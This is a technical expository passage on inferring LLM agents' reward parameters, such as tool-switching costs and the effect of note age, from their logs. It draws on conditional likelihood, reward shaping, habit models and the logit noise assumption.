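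Just after the agent re-reads the files, its history could continue 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 (history A) or 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 (history B).

| Step | Choice in A | Duration before the choice in A | Choice in B | Duration before the choice in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Afterwards | | 3 | | 2 |

In both histories the agent makes two choices at duration 0, two at duration 1 and one at duration 2. The denominators of the softmax therefore multiply to the same product, as they did in the comparison for switching costs. The numerators differ. In A the agent carries on once at duration 1 and once at duration 2, while in B it carries on twice at duration 1. The context effect appears four times in each and cancels, which leaves

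$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = b(2) - b(1) + w_i(3) - w_i(2)$$

For an agent that doesn't plan, the last two terms are zero, and the log ratio is the change in payoff as the notes age from one step to two. An agent that plans also considers that A leaves it with notes three steps old and B with notes two steps old. How much this matters depends on the prompt. An agent told to re-read constantly will soon replace the notes anyway, but one told to avoid re-reading may have to keep using them for a long time.

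Suppose the payoff from carrying on falls by 1 with each step of age until the notes are three steps old, and then stays constant. The true change in payoff from duration 1 to duration 2 is then −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the log ratio is −1.05 when the context effect is 0, −1.14 when it is 2 and −1.29 when it is 4. Pooling deployments would give an estimate between −1.05 and −1.29, depending on the mix of prompts. More logs would make that estimate more precise but no closer to −1.

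A different pair of histories would not solve the problem. The agent can reach duration $d+1$ only by carrying on at duration $d$, so $b(d)$ and $w_i(d+1)$ always enter the probability of a history together. Any statistic that cancels $w_i(d+1)$ therefore cancels $b(d)$ too. Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove this in Proposition 4. For a planner, the sufficient statistic has to include the duration at which the history ends and the number of choices made at each duration. Once these are fixed, every term that depends on $b(d)$ is fixed as well.

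The payoffs of an agent that doesn't plan can be identified because the duration at the end is free to vary. Proposition 3 shows that the agent's logs identify every $b(d)$ up to $d = T-2$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For example, the log ratio of the probability of 0, 1, 1, 1 to that of 1, 1, 0, 1 is $b(2)$.

If the difference $w_i(3)-w_i(2)$ were the same in every context, the analyst could identify the sum of the payoff change and a shared continuation term. Aguirregabiria and colleagues observe in a footnote, without proving it, that the difference seems to be free of context only when it is zero, because the continuation value is a nonlinear function of the context effect.

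Proposition 4 limits what conditioning can identify, but a method that uses the Bellman equation might identify more from the same logs. The equation ties $w_i(d)$ to the payoffs, the context effect and the discount factor, whereas conditioning treats it as a completely unknown function of the context. Aguirregabiria notes that in some other fixed-effects models, researchers have found ways to identify parameters that conditional likelihood apparently misses.

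An analyst can check for this problem by comparing the log ratio of A to B across groups of deployments, such as banks and game studios. The groups can be defined by any trait that was fixed before the logs began. If the ratio contains only reward parameters, it should be the same in every group, even if the prompts differ between groups. A clear difference would mean that the ratio contains something besides shared payoffs. But it takes about a thousand logs of A or B in each group to tell a log ratio of −1.05 from one of −1.29 with reasonable confidence.

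### Payoffs that stop changing

To get around this problem, Aguirregabiria and colleagues propose assuming that the payoff from carrying on stops changing once duration reaches some $d^*$, so that $b(d) = b(d^*)$ whenever $d \geq d^*$. All notes at least $d^*$ steps old then have the same current payoff from carrying on and the same continuation value.

Suppose $d^*$ is 2. If the agent carries on, notes that are one step old become two steps old, and notes that are two steps old become three steps old. Notes three steps old are no worse than notes two steps old, so the future is the same in both cases and $w_i(3) = w_i(2)$. The log ratio of A to B is then $b(2)-b(1)$ for every prompt, and the analyst can pool all deployments.

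Only this last increment, $b(d^*) - b(d^*-1)$, becomes identified (Proposition 5). If $d^*$ is 3, the logs identify the change from two steps to three, but not the change from one to two. If the payoff falls by 1, then by 0.5, then by 0.1, and then levels off, the logs identify only the 0.1, which is the least important of the three changes and the hardest to distinguish from zero. In the 2022 paper, Aguirregabiria assumes that payoffs fall linearly until $d^*$, so the last increment determines all the earlier ones. The earlier increments then come from this assumption, which the logs do not test.

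The histories also have to cover $2d^*+1$ steps after an initial re-read, which is five steps when $d^*$ is 2 and 21 when it is 10. In general, A has $d^*-1$ steps of carrying on, one re-read and $d^*+1$ more steps of carrying on, while B has $d^*$ steps of carrying on before the re-read and $d^*$ after it. The first $d^*-1$ steps are the same in both, so the log can start later if it records how old the notes were at its start. Even so, long histories that match either pattern exactly are rare.

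The assumption that payoffs level off is plausible for notes that are simply out of date once somebody has edited the files, but much less plausible for a cost that keeps accumulating. If an agent pays for every token in its transcript and can choose when to summarise it, the cost of each step keeps rising for as long as the agent goes without a summary.

#### Finding the duration at which payoffs level off

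The analyst doesn't have to know $d^*$ in advance. Let $A_n$ and $B_n$ be the pair of histories described above, with $n$ in place of $d^*$, so that the A and B in the table are $A_2$ and $B_2$. When $n$ is greater than $d^*$, neither the payoff nor the continuation value changes, so the log ratio of $A_n$ to $B_n$ is zero. When $n$ equals $d^*$, the log ratio is the last increment, which is not zero. When $n$ is smaller, the log ratio can take any value because it still contains continuation values. So $d^*$ is the largest $n$ for which the log ratio is not zero (Proposition 6).

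With seven steps after a re-read, the analyst can examine $n = 1$, 2 and 3. If the log ratio is zero at 3 but not at 2, then $d^*$ is 2. If it is not zero at 3, $d^*$ could be 3 or larger, and the analyst must either assume it is 3 or collect longer logs. The log ratio at $n = 3$ can still reflect a later change in payoffs. If payoffs were flat between two and five steps and then fell sharply at six, a planner would prepare for the fall in advance, so the log ratio at $n = 3$ would differ from zero.

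In a finite set of logs, the ratios are never exactly zero, and a larger $d^*$ always fits at least as well because it leaves more ratios unrestricted. Aguirregabiria and colleagues therefore choose $d^*$ with the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for each additional free parameter, here half the logarithm of the number of logs for each increase of 1 in $d^*$. The probability of choosing the right value tends to one as the number of logs grows (Proposition 13), and it was above 95% in all their simulations.

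Suppose 10,000 logs contain 150 cases of $A_2$ and 400 of $B_2$, and 95 cases of $A_3$ and 105 of $B_3$. The penalty is about 4.6 per step. Allowing the ratio at $n=2$ to differ from zero raises the log-likelihood by 59, far more than the penalty. Doing the same at $n=3$ raises it by only 0.25. The analyst therefore sets $d^*$ to 2 and estimates the last increment as $\ln(150/400)$, or about −0.98, with a standard error of about 0.10.

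That standard error treats the choice of $d^*$ as certain. Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that this can mislead in finite samples when the last increment is close to zero, because the criterion may then pick the wrong duration. The 2022 paper also sets the duration after a purchase to 1 instead of 0 but doesn't adjust the rule for finding $d^*$, so the rule as stated there gives a value one too low.

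An appendix to the 2019 version extends the results to durations, such as the age of the notes, that grow by a random amount at each step. This would happen if colleagues edited the files at unpredictable times. The random part must be independent of the current state and across steps, and the agent must not know it when it chooses. The analyst still has to observe how old the notes are.

### Several options with duration dependence

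If an agent has more than two options, some comparisons remain usable when it plans ahead, even if payoffs never level off. Suppose the support agent has web search as tool 2, and the appeal of help searches and web searches now depends on how long the agent has kept to them, while the appeal of account look-ups does not.

After an earlier account look-up, the histories 0, 1, 2 and 1, 0, 2 both end with the agent having just switched to web searches, so they leave it in the same state. The log ratio is, as before, the extra cost of going from help searches to web searches through an account look-up instead of directly. Continuation values cancel without any assumption about $d^*$ (Proposition 10).

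When the agent plans ahead, comparing the histories 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1 no longer identifies the cost of a round trip. The first history ends with two consecutive help searches and the second with only one, so a planner faces different futures after them. With $J+1$ tools, the analyst loses $J$ of the $J^2$ combinations of switching costs that the logs would identify without duration dependence, and keeps the other $J(J-1)$. With three tools, two of the four combinations remain identified. These are the cost of the detour from help searches to web searches and the cost of the one in the opposite direction.

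This works only if one option has no duration dependence, meaning that it does not become more or less rewarding with repetition. The analyst should use that option as tool 0, because the two histories contain different runs of tool 0.

The table shows what conditioning identifies in each case, assuming that choice noise is logistic and that the context effect adds a constant to each option's present reward.

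| What affects payoffs | Agent that does not plan | Agent that plans |
|---|---|---|
| Last choice, two options | Round-trip switching cost | The same |
| Last choice, $J+1$ options | $J^2$ combinations of switching costs | The same |
| Duration, two options, no levelling off | $b(d)$ for $d = 1$ to $T-2$ | Nothing |
| Duration, two options, levelling off at $d^*$ | $b(d)$ for $d = 1$ to $T-2$ | $d^*$ and the last increment, from histories of $2d^*+1$ steps |
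| Duration and last choice, $J+1$ options | $J(J-1)$ detour costs and $b(d)$ for each option except tool 0 | $J(J-1)$ detour costs, plus the last increment for each option whose payoff levels off |
| A changing attribute of the task or tool | Its weight, from logs in which the attribute repeats | Its weight, if part of the change is temporary |

### Weights on observed attributes

Attributes raise a new difficulty because the agent may use their present values to predict their future ones. Suppose each second of delay in the help search lowers its attractiveness by 0.5. If the search is slow now and slow spells tend to last, a planner expects to use it less in later steps too. Being in a position to use it is then worth less, so the delay affects the present reward and also changes the continuation value by an amount that depends on the prompt.

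The 2019 paper avoids this by comparing only steps at which the attributes are the same. This comparison can identify the switching cost but not the weight on the attribute. Aguirregabiria found a way to identify such a weight in a model of shoppers choosing between brands, where the attribute is price.

The solution is to split the price into a persistent part and a transitory part. In many supermarkets, a product has a regular price and a promotional price that both stay the same for months, while promotions come unpredictably and last no more than a week. Suppose that, once we know the regular and promotional prices, knowing whether there is a promotion this week doesn't help us predict next week's price. A promotion then gives a shopper a reason to buy now but no reason to change any expectation about the future, so it affects the present payoff but not the continuation value.

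The same reasoning applies to the support agent. Let the delay at step $t$ be $x_t = z_t + e_t$, where $z_t$ is the usual response time of the help search and $e_t$ is a passing network fault. The agent sees both parts. Let $\theta$ be the weight on the delay and $w_i(z)$ the part of the log odds that comes from planning, which depends on the usual response time but not on the fault. For histories that start from tool 0, and in which both parts of the delay are the same at the second and third steps,

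$$\ln\frac{P(0,1,1)}{P(1,0,1)} = \gamma + \theta\,(x_2 - x_1) + w_i(z_2) - w_i(z_1)$$

The first two terms are the ones Honoré and Kyriazidou's comparison gives for an agent that doesn't plan. The last two cancel if the usual response time is also the same at the first step. A fault that occurs only at the first step then changes $x_1$ without changing $z_1$, and the logs identify $\theta$.

Suppose the round-trip switching cost is 2. The log ratio is 2 in logs with no fault. It is 3 in logs where a fault adds a two-second delay at the first step and is gone by the second step, because the delay discouraged the agent from searching immediately. This increase of 1 for two seconds of delay gives the correct weight of −0.5 per second, whatever the prompt and the discount factor.

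The estimated weight would be wrong if the change in delay were lasting. Suppose instead that the help search was two seconds slower at the first step because of old hardware, and that an upgrade the agent had not expected then removed the delay permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a context effect of 1 once the delay is gone, the log ratio is 3.56 and the estimated weight is −0.78. With a context effect of 3, the estimated weight is −0.54. The error is smaller in the second case because that agent will mostly use the help search whether or not it is slow.

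Aguirregabiria's model requires four purchases per shopper, which here means the first recorded choice and three more. The shopper may go some weeks without buying, as long as the gap between the second and third purchases equals the gap between the third and fourth. In this model, the weight on price remains identified even when payoffs depend on the time since the last purchase, because every purchase resets that time to 1, whether or not the shopper changes brand.

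The matching works only if the persistent part sometimes stays constant. Aguirregabiria discusses evidence that the chance of a promotion depends on the time since the last one. That time would belong to the persistent part because it helps shoppers predict prices, but it changes every week, so no two weeks match. Network faults would raise the same problem if they became more likely the longer a server had run without a restart. The matching would work again if the chance of a fault depended only on whether the server had been running for more than, say, a day.

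The analyst must also be able to tell the two parts apart. Aguirregabiria argues that this is straightforward for supermarket prices, which jump between two levels. For response times, the analyst might need a record of the tool's performance over a longer period than any one log covers. The delays must also be unrelated to the noise in the agent's choices. This condition fails if a burst of help searches by the agent slows the tool down.

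The analysis also assumes that the agent's expectations match how the attribute actually behaves. A temporary fault cancels from the continuation value only if the agent treats it as temporary. If a language-model agent takes one slow reply as a sign that the tool is about to fail, its expectations change with the fault, and the estimated weight reflects both its dislike of waiting and its mistaken forecast.

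## Whether a recovered parameter belongs to a reward function

Conditioning on a sufficient statistic yields a number that does not depend on the hidden prompt. To call that number a switching cost, the analyst must also assume that the agent's choices come from a reward function, and that no other reward function fits the logs equally well with a different switching cost. Either assumption can fail, because the agent may repeat itself out of habit and many reward functions lead to the same choices.

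### Reward functions that lead to the same choices

If two reward functions have the same soft-optimal policy, an agent produces the same logs with either, and no amount of data can tell them apart. Potential shaping turns one such function into another. It starts from a potential $\Phi$, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

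Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Kang shows that this doesn't change the policy. The full value $Q(s,a)$ of every action in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and a softmax depends only on differences between values.

Suppose the support agent has a context effect of 1, a switching cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. All numbers for the support and coding agents are invented. Let the potential be 1 when the last tool was the help search (tool 1) and 0 when it was the account look-up (tool 0).

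| Last tool | Tool chosen | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With the original reward, the agent loses 1 for switching in either direction. With the shaped reward, it earns 0.9 from every help search, loses nothing when it switches to the help search, and loses 2 when it switches back. Yet with both rewards, it has a 64% chance of moving from tool 0 to tool 1 and a 93% chance of staying with tool 1.

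Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity when rewards depend only on the state and the action. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the states, exactly one reward function produces that policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \delta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

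The observed policy therefore gives no information about $v$. If we set $v$ to zero, the reward is the scaled logarithm of the choice probability, and the agent has no reason to plan. Counting unknowns gives the same result. A problem with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $nk$ rewards, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, leaving $n$ degrees of freedom. The support agent has four rewards, and its policy fixes only two combinations of them. Kang traces the economists' version of this theorem to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar.

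More reward functions fit the same policy if the reward can depend on what happens after the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a softmax policy then determines the reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Redistribution means changing the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. Suppose half of all help searches find a relevant page. An agent that earns 1 from every search has the same expected reward as one that earns 2 from a successful search and nothing from a failed one. If better help pages raised the success rate to 90%, the expected rewards would be 1 and 1.8, and the two agents would start to behave differently.

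Logs also don't determine the rewards in situations the agent never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result to general state and action spaces, with the same exception for cases of probability zero.

The ambiguity is harmless if the analyst only wants to reproduce the agent's behaviour in the same environment, but it matters when something changes, such as the discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a reward function inferred from a softmax policy may give the wrong optimal policy at any other discount factor, however close, unless actions have no influence on what happens next. For example, if a developer trained a new agent that did not look ahead on each of the two reward functions in the table, the agent with the original reward would move from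 tool 0 to tool 1 in 50% of cases, and the agent with the shaped reward in 71%.

Cao and colleagues show that data from two discount factors or two environments can often determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this fails when shaping in each environment can turn the true reward into the same alternative reward.

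### Which contrasts survive shaping

Conditional likelihood recovers particular contrasts (sums and differences of rewards) rather than the whole reward function. Some of these contrasts have the same value in every reward function that fits the logs.

For the switching cost, the analyst compares the histories 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1 after an earlier use of tool 0. Write $r(j,k)$ for the reward of choosing tool $k$ after tool $j$. Adding up the rewards along each history and subtracting gives

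$$\gamma = \{r(1,1) - r(1,0)\} - \{r(0,1) - r(0,0)\}$$

This double difference is the advantage of tool 1 over tool 0 after using tool 1, minus the same advantage after using tool 0. Shaping subtracts the potential of the current state from both rewards inside each pair of braces, so that term cancels. Shaping also adds $\delta\{\Phi(1)-\Phi(0)\}$ to each advantage, because a tool leads to the same next state wherever the agent starts. Subtracting one advantage from the other removes this term. In the table, the double difference is 2 for both reward functions.

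All equivalent reward functions therefore have the same round-trip switching cost. If a developer trained one agent on each of the two functions with a new discount factor, the agents would choose tools at different rates, but the cost would still be 2. The detour costs for agents with three or more tools are double differences of the same kind, so shaping does not change them either. Nor does it change the weight on a passing network fault, as long as the usual response time is the same at each step compared.

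The duration model is different, because one of the two histories leaves the coding agent with notes three steps old and the other with notes two steps old. The agent chooses equally often at each duration in both, so the potentials of the states it leaves cancel. The potentials of the final states do not, and the recovered contrast becomes

$$b(2) - b(1) + \delta\,\{\Phi(3) - \Phi(2)\}$$

As before, $b(d)$ is the change in the payoff from carrying on when the notes are $d$ steps old. The extra term has the same form as the difference in continuation values that prevented the analyst from identifying payoffs in this model. Shaping raises the reward contrast and lowers the difference in continuation values by the same amount, and the analyst can recover only their sum from the logs.

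The analyst can only separate the two by restricting the payoffs. If the payoffs from carrying on and from re-reading both level off at two steps, any potential that keeps them level must have the same value at durations two and three, so the extra term is zero.

We cannot confirm from the logs that the agent's actual reward has this shape. Suppose the true change from $b(1)$ to $b(2)$ is −1 and payoffs are level from then on. Suppose we then add a bonus of 0.45 when the agent lets its notes reach three steps old, a penalty of 0.05 each time it carries on after that, and a penalty of 0.5 when it re-reads the files. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalties exactly offset the bonus, so the agent behaves as before. But the change in payoff is now −0.55, and payoffs are no longer level after two steps. The procedure for finding $d^*$, the duration at which payoffs level off, therefore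 finds where behaviour levels off, and we have to assume that the reward levels off at the same point.

The duration model also assumes that re-reading has the same immediate payoff however old the notes are. In the general version of this assumption, which Kang discusses, the reward of one designated action is set to a known value in every state. If the transition probabilities and discount factor are also known, this removes the shaping ambiguity completely. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation because it doesn't restrict the behaviour the model can represent. But it is a substantive claim if the analyst wants to know the agent's actual reward. For example, if older notes take longer to re-read because they have more edits to read through, an estimated change of −1 could be a fall of 1.5 in the payoff from carrying on, partly offset by a rise of 0.5 in the cost of re-reading.

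### What the logs leave open

Even when shaping leaves a contrast unchanged, much of the reward function remains unknown. In the original reward above, the penalty for switching is 1 in each direction. In the shaped reward, it is 0 for moving to the help search and 2 for moving back. An operator therefore couldn't learn from these logs whether reducing the penalty for moving to the help search would help, because in the shaped reward that penalty is already 0.

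The level of reward is also unknown. Adding a potential of 10 in every state lowers every reward by 1 when the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent acts as before. The analyst therefore can't tell from the logs whether the agent gains or loses from each tool call. If the agent can end the session, its choices reveal how calls compare with stopping, but the analyst still has to assume a reward for stopping.

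The discount factor also remains unknown, because conditioning removes the continuation value without measuring it. The context effects remain unknown as well. For example, a few operators' prompts might make the agent favour products that pay a commission. If that preference adds a constant to the appeal of those products, it is part of the context effect and does not change the estimated switching cost.

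Finally, every estimate is relative to the noise scale, which an operator can change without retraining the agent. A language model's sampling temperature divides the scores of possible next tokens before the softmax. If a single token determines which tool the agent chooses, halving the temperature doubles the log ratio between any two tools' probabilities. An estimated round-trip penalty of 2 becomes 4, although the reward has not changed.

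Ratios of reward parameters avoid this problem. If the estimated penalty is 2 for a round trip and 0.5 for each second of a tool's delay, a round trip is as bad as four seconds of delay. Halving the temperature doubles the estimates to 4 and 1, but a round trip is still as bad as four seconds of delay. An analyst comparing two agents should therefore compare these ratios, unless both agents are known to have the same noise scale.

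### Habit as an alternative explanation

The analysis so far assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward. A sceptic can object that the method finds only a regularity of behaviour. A language-model agent usually has its earlier tool calls in its context window when it chooses the next one, and it may tend to copy them even if switching carries no penalty.

Suppose such an agent adds 1 to the score of whichever tool it used last, then applies a softmax. Its log odds of choosing tool 1 equal the context effect plus 1 if it last used tool 1, and the context effect minus 1 if it last used tool 0. The analyst recovers a round-trip cost of 2, the same as for an agent with a switching cost of 1. With a context effect of 1.56, the agent with the habit has the same choice probabilities as the planner in the table. Because the analyst leaves the distribution of context effects unrestricted, the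 habit and the switching cost fit any set of logs equally well.

For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. Both agents will be slow to return to the help search after an unexpected outage. But if an operator makes switching free, for example by carrying the customer's details over from one tool to the other, the planner with a switching cost will choose the help search 73% of the time, whichever tool it used last. The agent with the habit will still choose it 64% of the time after tool 0 and 93% after tool 1.

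An experiment could sometimes distinguish the planner from the agent with the habit. Suppose the operator announces that account look-ups will be unavailable at the next step. An agent that has just used tool 0 must then switch either now or at that step. The planner's probability of switching now therefore rises from 64% to 71%, while that of the agent with the habit stays at 64%. An agent that has a real switching cost but doesn't look ahead would also stay at 64%, so only a change in behaviour would be informative. The operator would also need a control message, because just naming a tool might affect a language model's choice.

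### Estimating habits and preferences together

Another approach is to build habits into the model. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this for language models playing economic games. Each action $a$ in state $s$ has a score

$$\beta\, q(s,a) + b\,R_a$$

where $q(s,a)$ is the value of the action according to the agent's preferences, $\beta$ is the precision with which the agent follows those values, and $R_a$ is 1 if the agent took the same action in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A positive $b$ is a tendency to repeat. The agent applies a softmax to these scores.

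The model allows for two further imperfections. With probability $\omega$ the agent considers only the immediate consequences of an action, and otherwise it plans to the end of the game, possibly with discounting. With probability $\epsilon$ it lapses and picks an action at random. Abels and colleagues estimate all these quantities together with the agent's preferences, which are weights on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs and an environmental outcome.

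They tested the model on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three social dilemmas, games in which individual and collective interests can conflict. In the public goods game, a contribution costs the player more than it returns but raises the total payoff, at least when both players earn at the same rate. In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose part of their money if together they contribute too little. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

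Each game lasted one to five rounds and was played with a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. The researchers wrote persona instructions for 24 preference profiles, such as caring only about the environment or valuing both players' payoffs equally. One profile gave zero weight to everything, which left 23 with numerical targets. For each combination of model, persona and game, they collected choices in 500 scenarios and repeated 100 of them ten times.

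The estimated preferences broadly followed the instructions. Across the preference dimensions, the correlation between target and estimate was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool resource dilemma. The correlation was 0.83 for estimates from a separate set of one-off choice tasks that economists and psychologists use to measure preferences. Individual weights could still be far from their targets. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the target weight on the environment was 1, and the average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool resource dilemma.

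In held-out scenarios from every game, estimating preferences and imperfections together also gave better predictions than fixing the preferences at their intended values and re-estimating only the imperfections. The joint model outperformed a model with no imperfections too, but that model was easy to beat because it assumed almost no randomness in the agent's choices. The second comparison doesn't show how much habits matter on their own, because it removed habits, limited planning, lapses and most of the noise together.

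The researchers then used the parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of an optimal planner with the intended preferences. The exceptions were some predictions for Qwen in the common-pool resource dilemma, and the predictions for Muse in the public goods game that used parameters fitted to the common-pool resource dilemma. However, the researchers transferred preferences and imperfections together, so successful transfer shows that the combined description is useful but not that it correctly separates preferences from imperfections. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the two jointly does not establish a unique separation.

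In these games, an analyst can distinguish a habit from a preference largely because the assumed preferences include no switching cost. Any repetition that the outcomes do not explain must then come from $b$ or from chance. An analyst who suspects a real switching cost can't make that assumption. In this model, an agent that plans would anticipate a switching cost but not its own habit, so the analyst could still separate the two by their different effects on planning. Doing so requires the right discount factor and the right model of how the agent plans. Conditional likelihood requires neither, but it can't separate a habit from a switching cost.

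### Fewer assumptions about planning

One defense of conditional likelihood is that it needs little information about planning, so fewer mistakes can affect it. This holds in the last-choice model, where even a badly mistaken forecast of the future cancels out of the conditional likelihood, as long as the forecast depends only on the hidden context and the tool the agent will hold next.

This covers agents that standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning handle badly. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study agents that do not discount by a constant factor per step, including agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Such agents can change their minds as time passes. In one of their examples, an agent buys a gym membership because the later benefits of exercise outweigh the effort,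 but when the time comes to exercise, it gives the effort more weight and goes home. Skalse and Abate show that behaviour generally does not identify the optimal policy for such agents. The round-trip switching cost can still be identified because it requires much less knowledge of the reward function than an optimal policy does.

The defence doesn't extend to habits, which affect the current choice directly and depend on the last tool in the same way as a switching cost. A related theorem in Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper covers inference that treats an agent's choices as a softmax of the values under an optimal policy. If the agent gives every action some probability, this inference is guaranteed to find the right optimal policies only if the agent's most likely actions are exactly its best ones. A strong enough habit breaks this condition, so the inference may find the wrong ones. For example,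 if tool 0 is better by 0.5 but the agent has just used tool 1 and habit adds 1 to tool 1's score, the agent will choose tool 1 62% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a more general difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward, even if they know the policy perfectly. The paper is about human behaviour, but the argument applies to any agent.

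Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not identify its preferences, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the agent has no preferences and a planner that always outputs the observed policy. Another is that it has the opposite of the preferences we would attribute to it, and a planner that seeks the worst outcome by those preferences. Similarly, a switching cost of 1 in an agent that favours high-value options gives the same logs as a switching bonus of 1 in an agent that favours low-value options. The sign of the estimate thus depends on the assumption that the agent is trying to gain reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, and they describe parts of their argument as only semi-formal.

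The argument shows that rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour without assumptions. Conditional likelihood assumes that the agent favours high-value options through a softmax and that its last choice matters only through payoffs and forecasts. The experiment with the announced outage also relies on an assumption of this kind, because an arbitrary planner could respond to the announcement in any way.

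But some assumptions are still more credible than others. An analyst can often defend the assumption that an agent trained to earn reward tends to favour high-value options, but would find it much harder to defend the assumption that the agent has no habits, especially if it started as a model trained to imitate text.

### Agents trained to stay close to a reference model

Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. In this case, the reference model's influence has an exact formula. The penalty at each step is $\lambda \log\{\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's policy and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

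The formula follows from the model that Cao and colleagues analyse, in which the agent receives a bonus of $-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ for keeping its choices random. Adding $\lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ to the reward turns this bonus into the penalty above. The best policy under the penalty is therefore

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\{Q(s,a)/\lambda\}$$

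where $Q(s,a)$ is the training reward plus the continuation value. Taking logarithms and forming the double difference cancels the continuation values, which leaves

$$\gamma = \frac{\gamma_r}{\lambda} + \gamma_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the round-trip switching cost in the training reward, and $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is the same contrast in the reference model's choices. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.4, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.3, the analyst recovers 0.4/0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1.

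Treating this number as the switching cost in the training reward would overstate that cost almost threefold. Multiplying by the penalty strength gives 0.55, which is still too high because it includes the reference model's tendency to repeat. If the training reward contained no switching cost, the estimate would be 0.3. Shaping can't remove the reference model's contribution, because the double difference is the same in every equivalent reward function.

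The estimate depends just as much on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. With the same reward and reference model, it would be 4.3 if $\lambda$ were 0.1 and 0.38 if $\lambda$ were 5. Two agents trained on identical rewards could therefore appear to have very different switching costs.

A developer with access to the reference model can correct for this by running that model on similar tasks and applying the same conditional comparison to the resulting logs. Subtracting the reference model's 0.3 from the estimate of 1.1 and multiplying by the penalty strength of 0.5 gives the correct 0.4. The developer could also train two agents from the same reference model with different penalties. Strengths of 0.5 and 1 would give estimates of 1.1 and 0.7, and the developer could solve for both unknown contrasts from these. An outside analyst who knows neither the penalty nor the reference model can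 identify only the sum.

Both corrections assume that training came close to the best policy under the penalty, that the deployed agent samples at temperature 1, and that the reference model's contrast is the same under every prompt. If some prompts make the reference model more repetitive than others, the developer cannot remove its contribution by subtracting a single number.

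## The premise that choice noise is logistic

The analyst recovers each number by assuming that the agent chooses by a softmax, whether that number reflects a reward, a habit or a reference model. With two tools, this is an assumption about the noise in the agent's choices. Let $v$ be the advantage of tool 1 over tool 0, including the context effect, and suppose the agent uses tool 1 whenever $v$ plus random noise is above zero. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that the agent uses tool 1. The logit model sets $F$ equal to the logistic function $\Lambda$.

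### Why cancellation needs the logit form

In the two-step logs where an error code raises the attractiveness of tool 1 by $\theta$ at the second step, any noise distribution gives

$$\frac{P(0,1)}{P(1,0)} = \frac{Q(\alpha_i+\theta)}{Q(\alpha_i)}, \qquad Q(v) = \frac{F(v)}{1-F(v)}$$

Here $Q$ is the odds of tool 1. The context effect cancels only if adding $\theta$ multiplies the odds by the same factor in every context. Among smooth functions, only exponentials have this property for every $\theta$, and $Q$ is exponential exactly when $F$ is logistic.

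A close approximation to the logistic function is not enough. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1.7, $F$ is within about one percentage point of $\Lambda$ everywhere. But with $\theta = 1$, the log ratio is 0.95 when the context effect is 0, 1.21 when it is 2 and 1.75 when it is 4. The ratio changes because the two distributions differ most, in relative terms, in the probabilities they give to unlikely choices, and a strong context makes one of the choices unlikely.

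Chamberlain (2010), in *Binary Response Models for Panel Data*, proves that no other method can avoid this problem in two-step logs. The theorem assumes that the noise has a known distribution, smooth and strictly increasing, which is the same at both steps. The two choices are independent given the context effect and the observed attributes, and the second step may have an effect of its own, like the error code. The analyst leaves the distribution of context effects unrestricted. If the attributes are bounded and $F$ is not logistic, then there is a range of parameter values that even unlimited data cannot identify. (A logistic $F$ may have any location and scale.)

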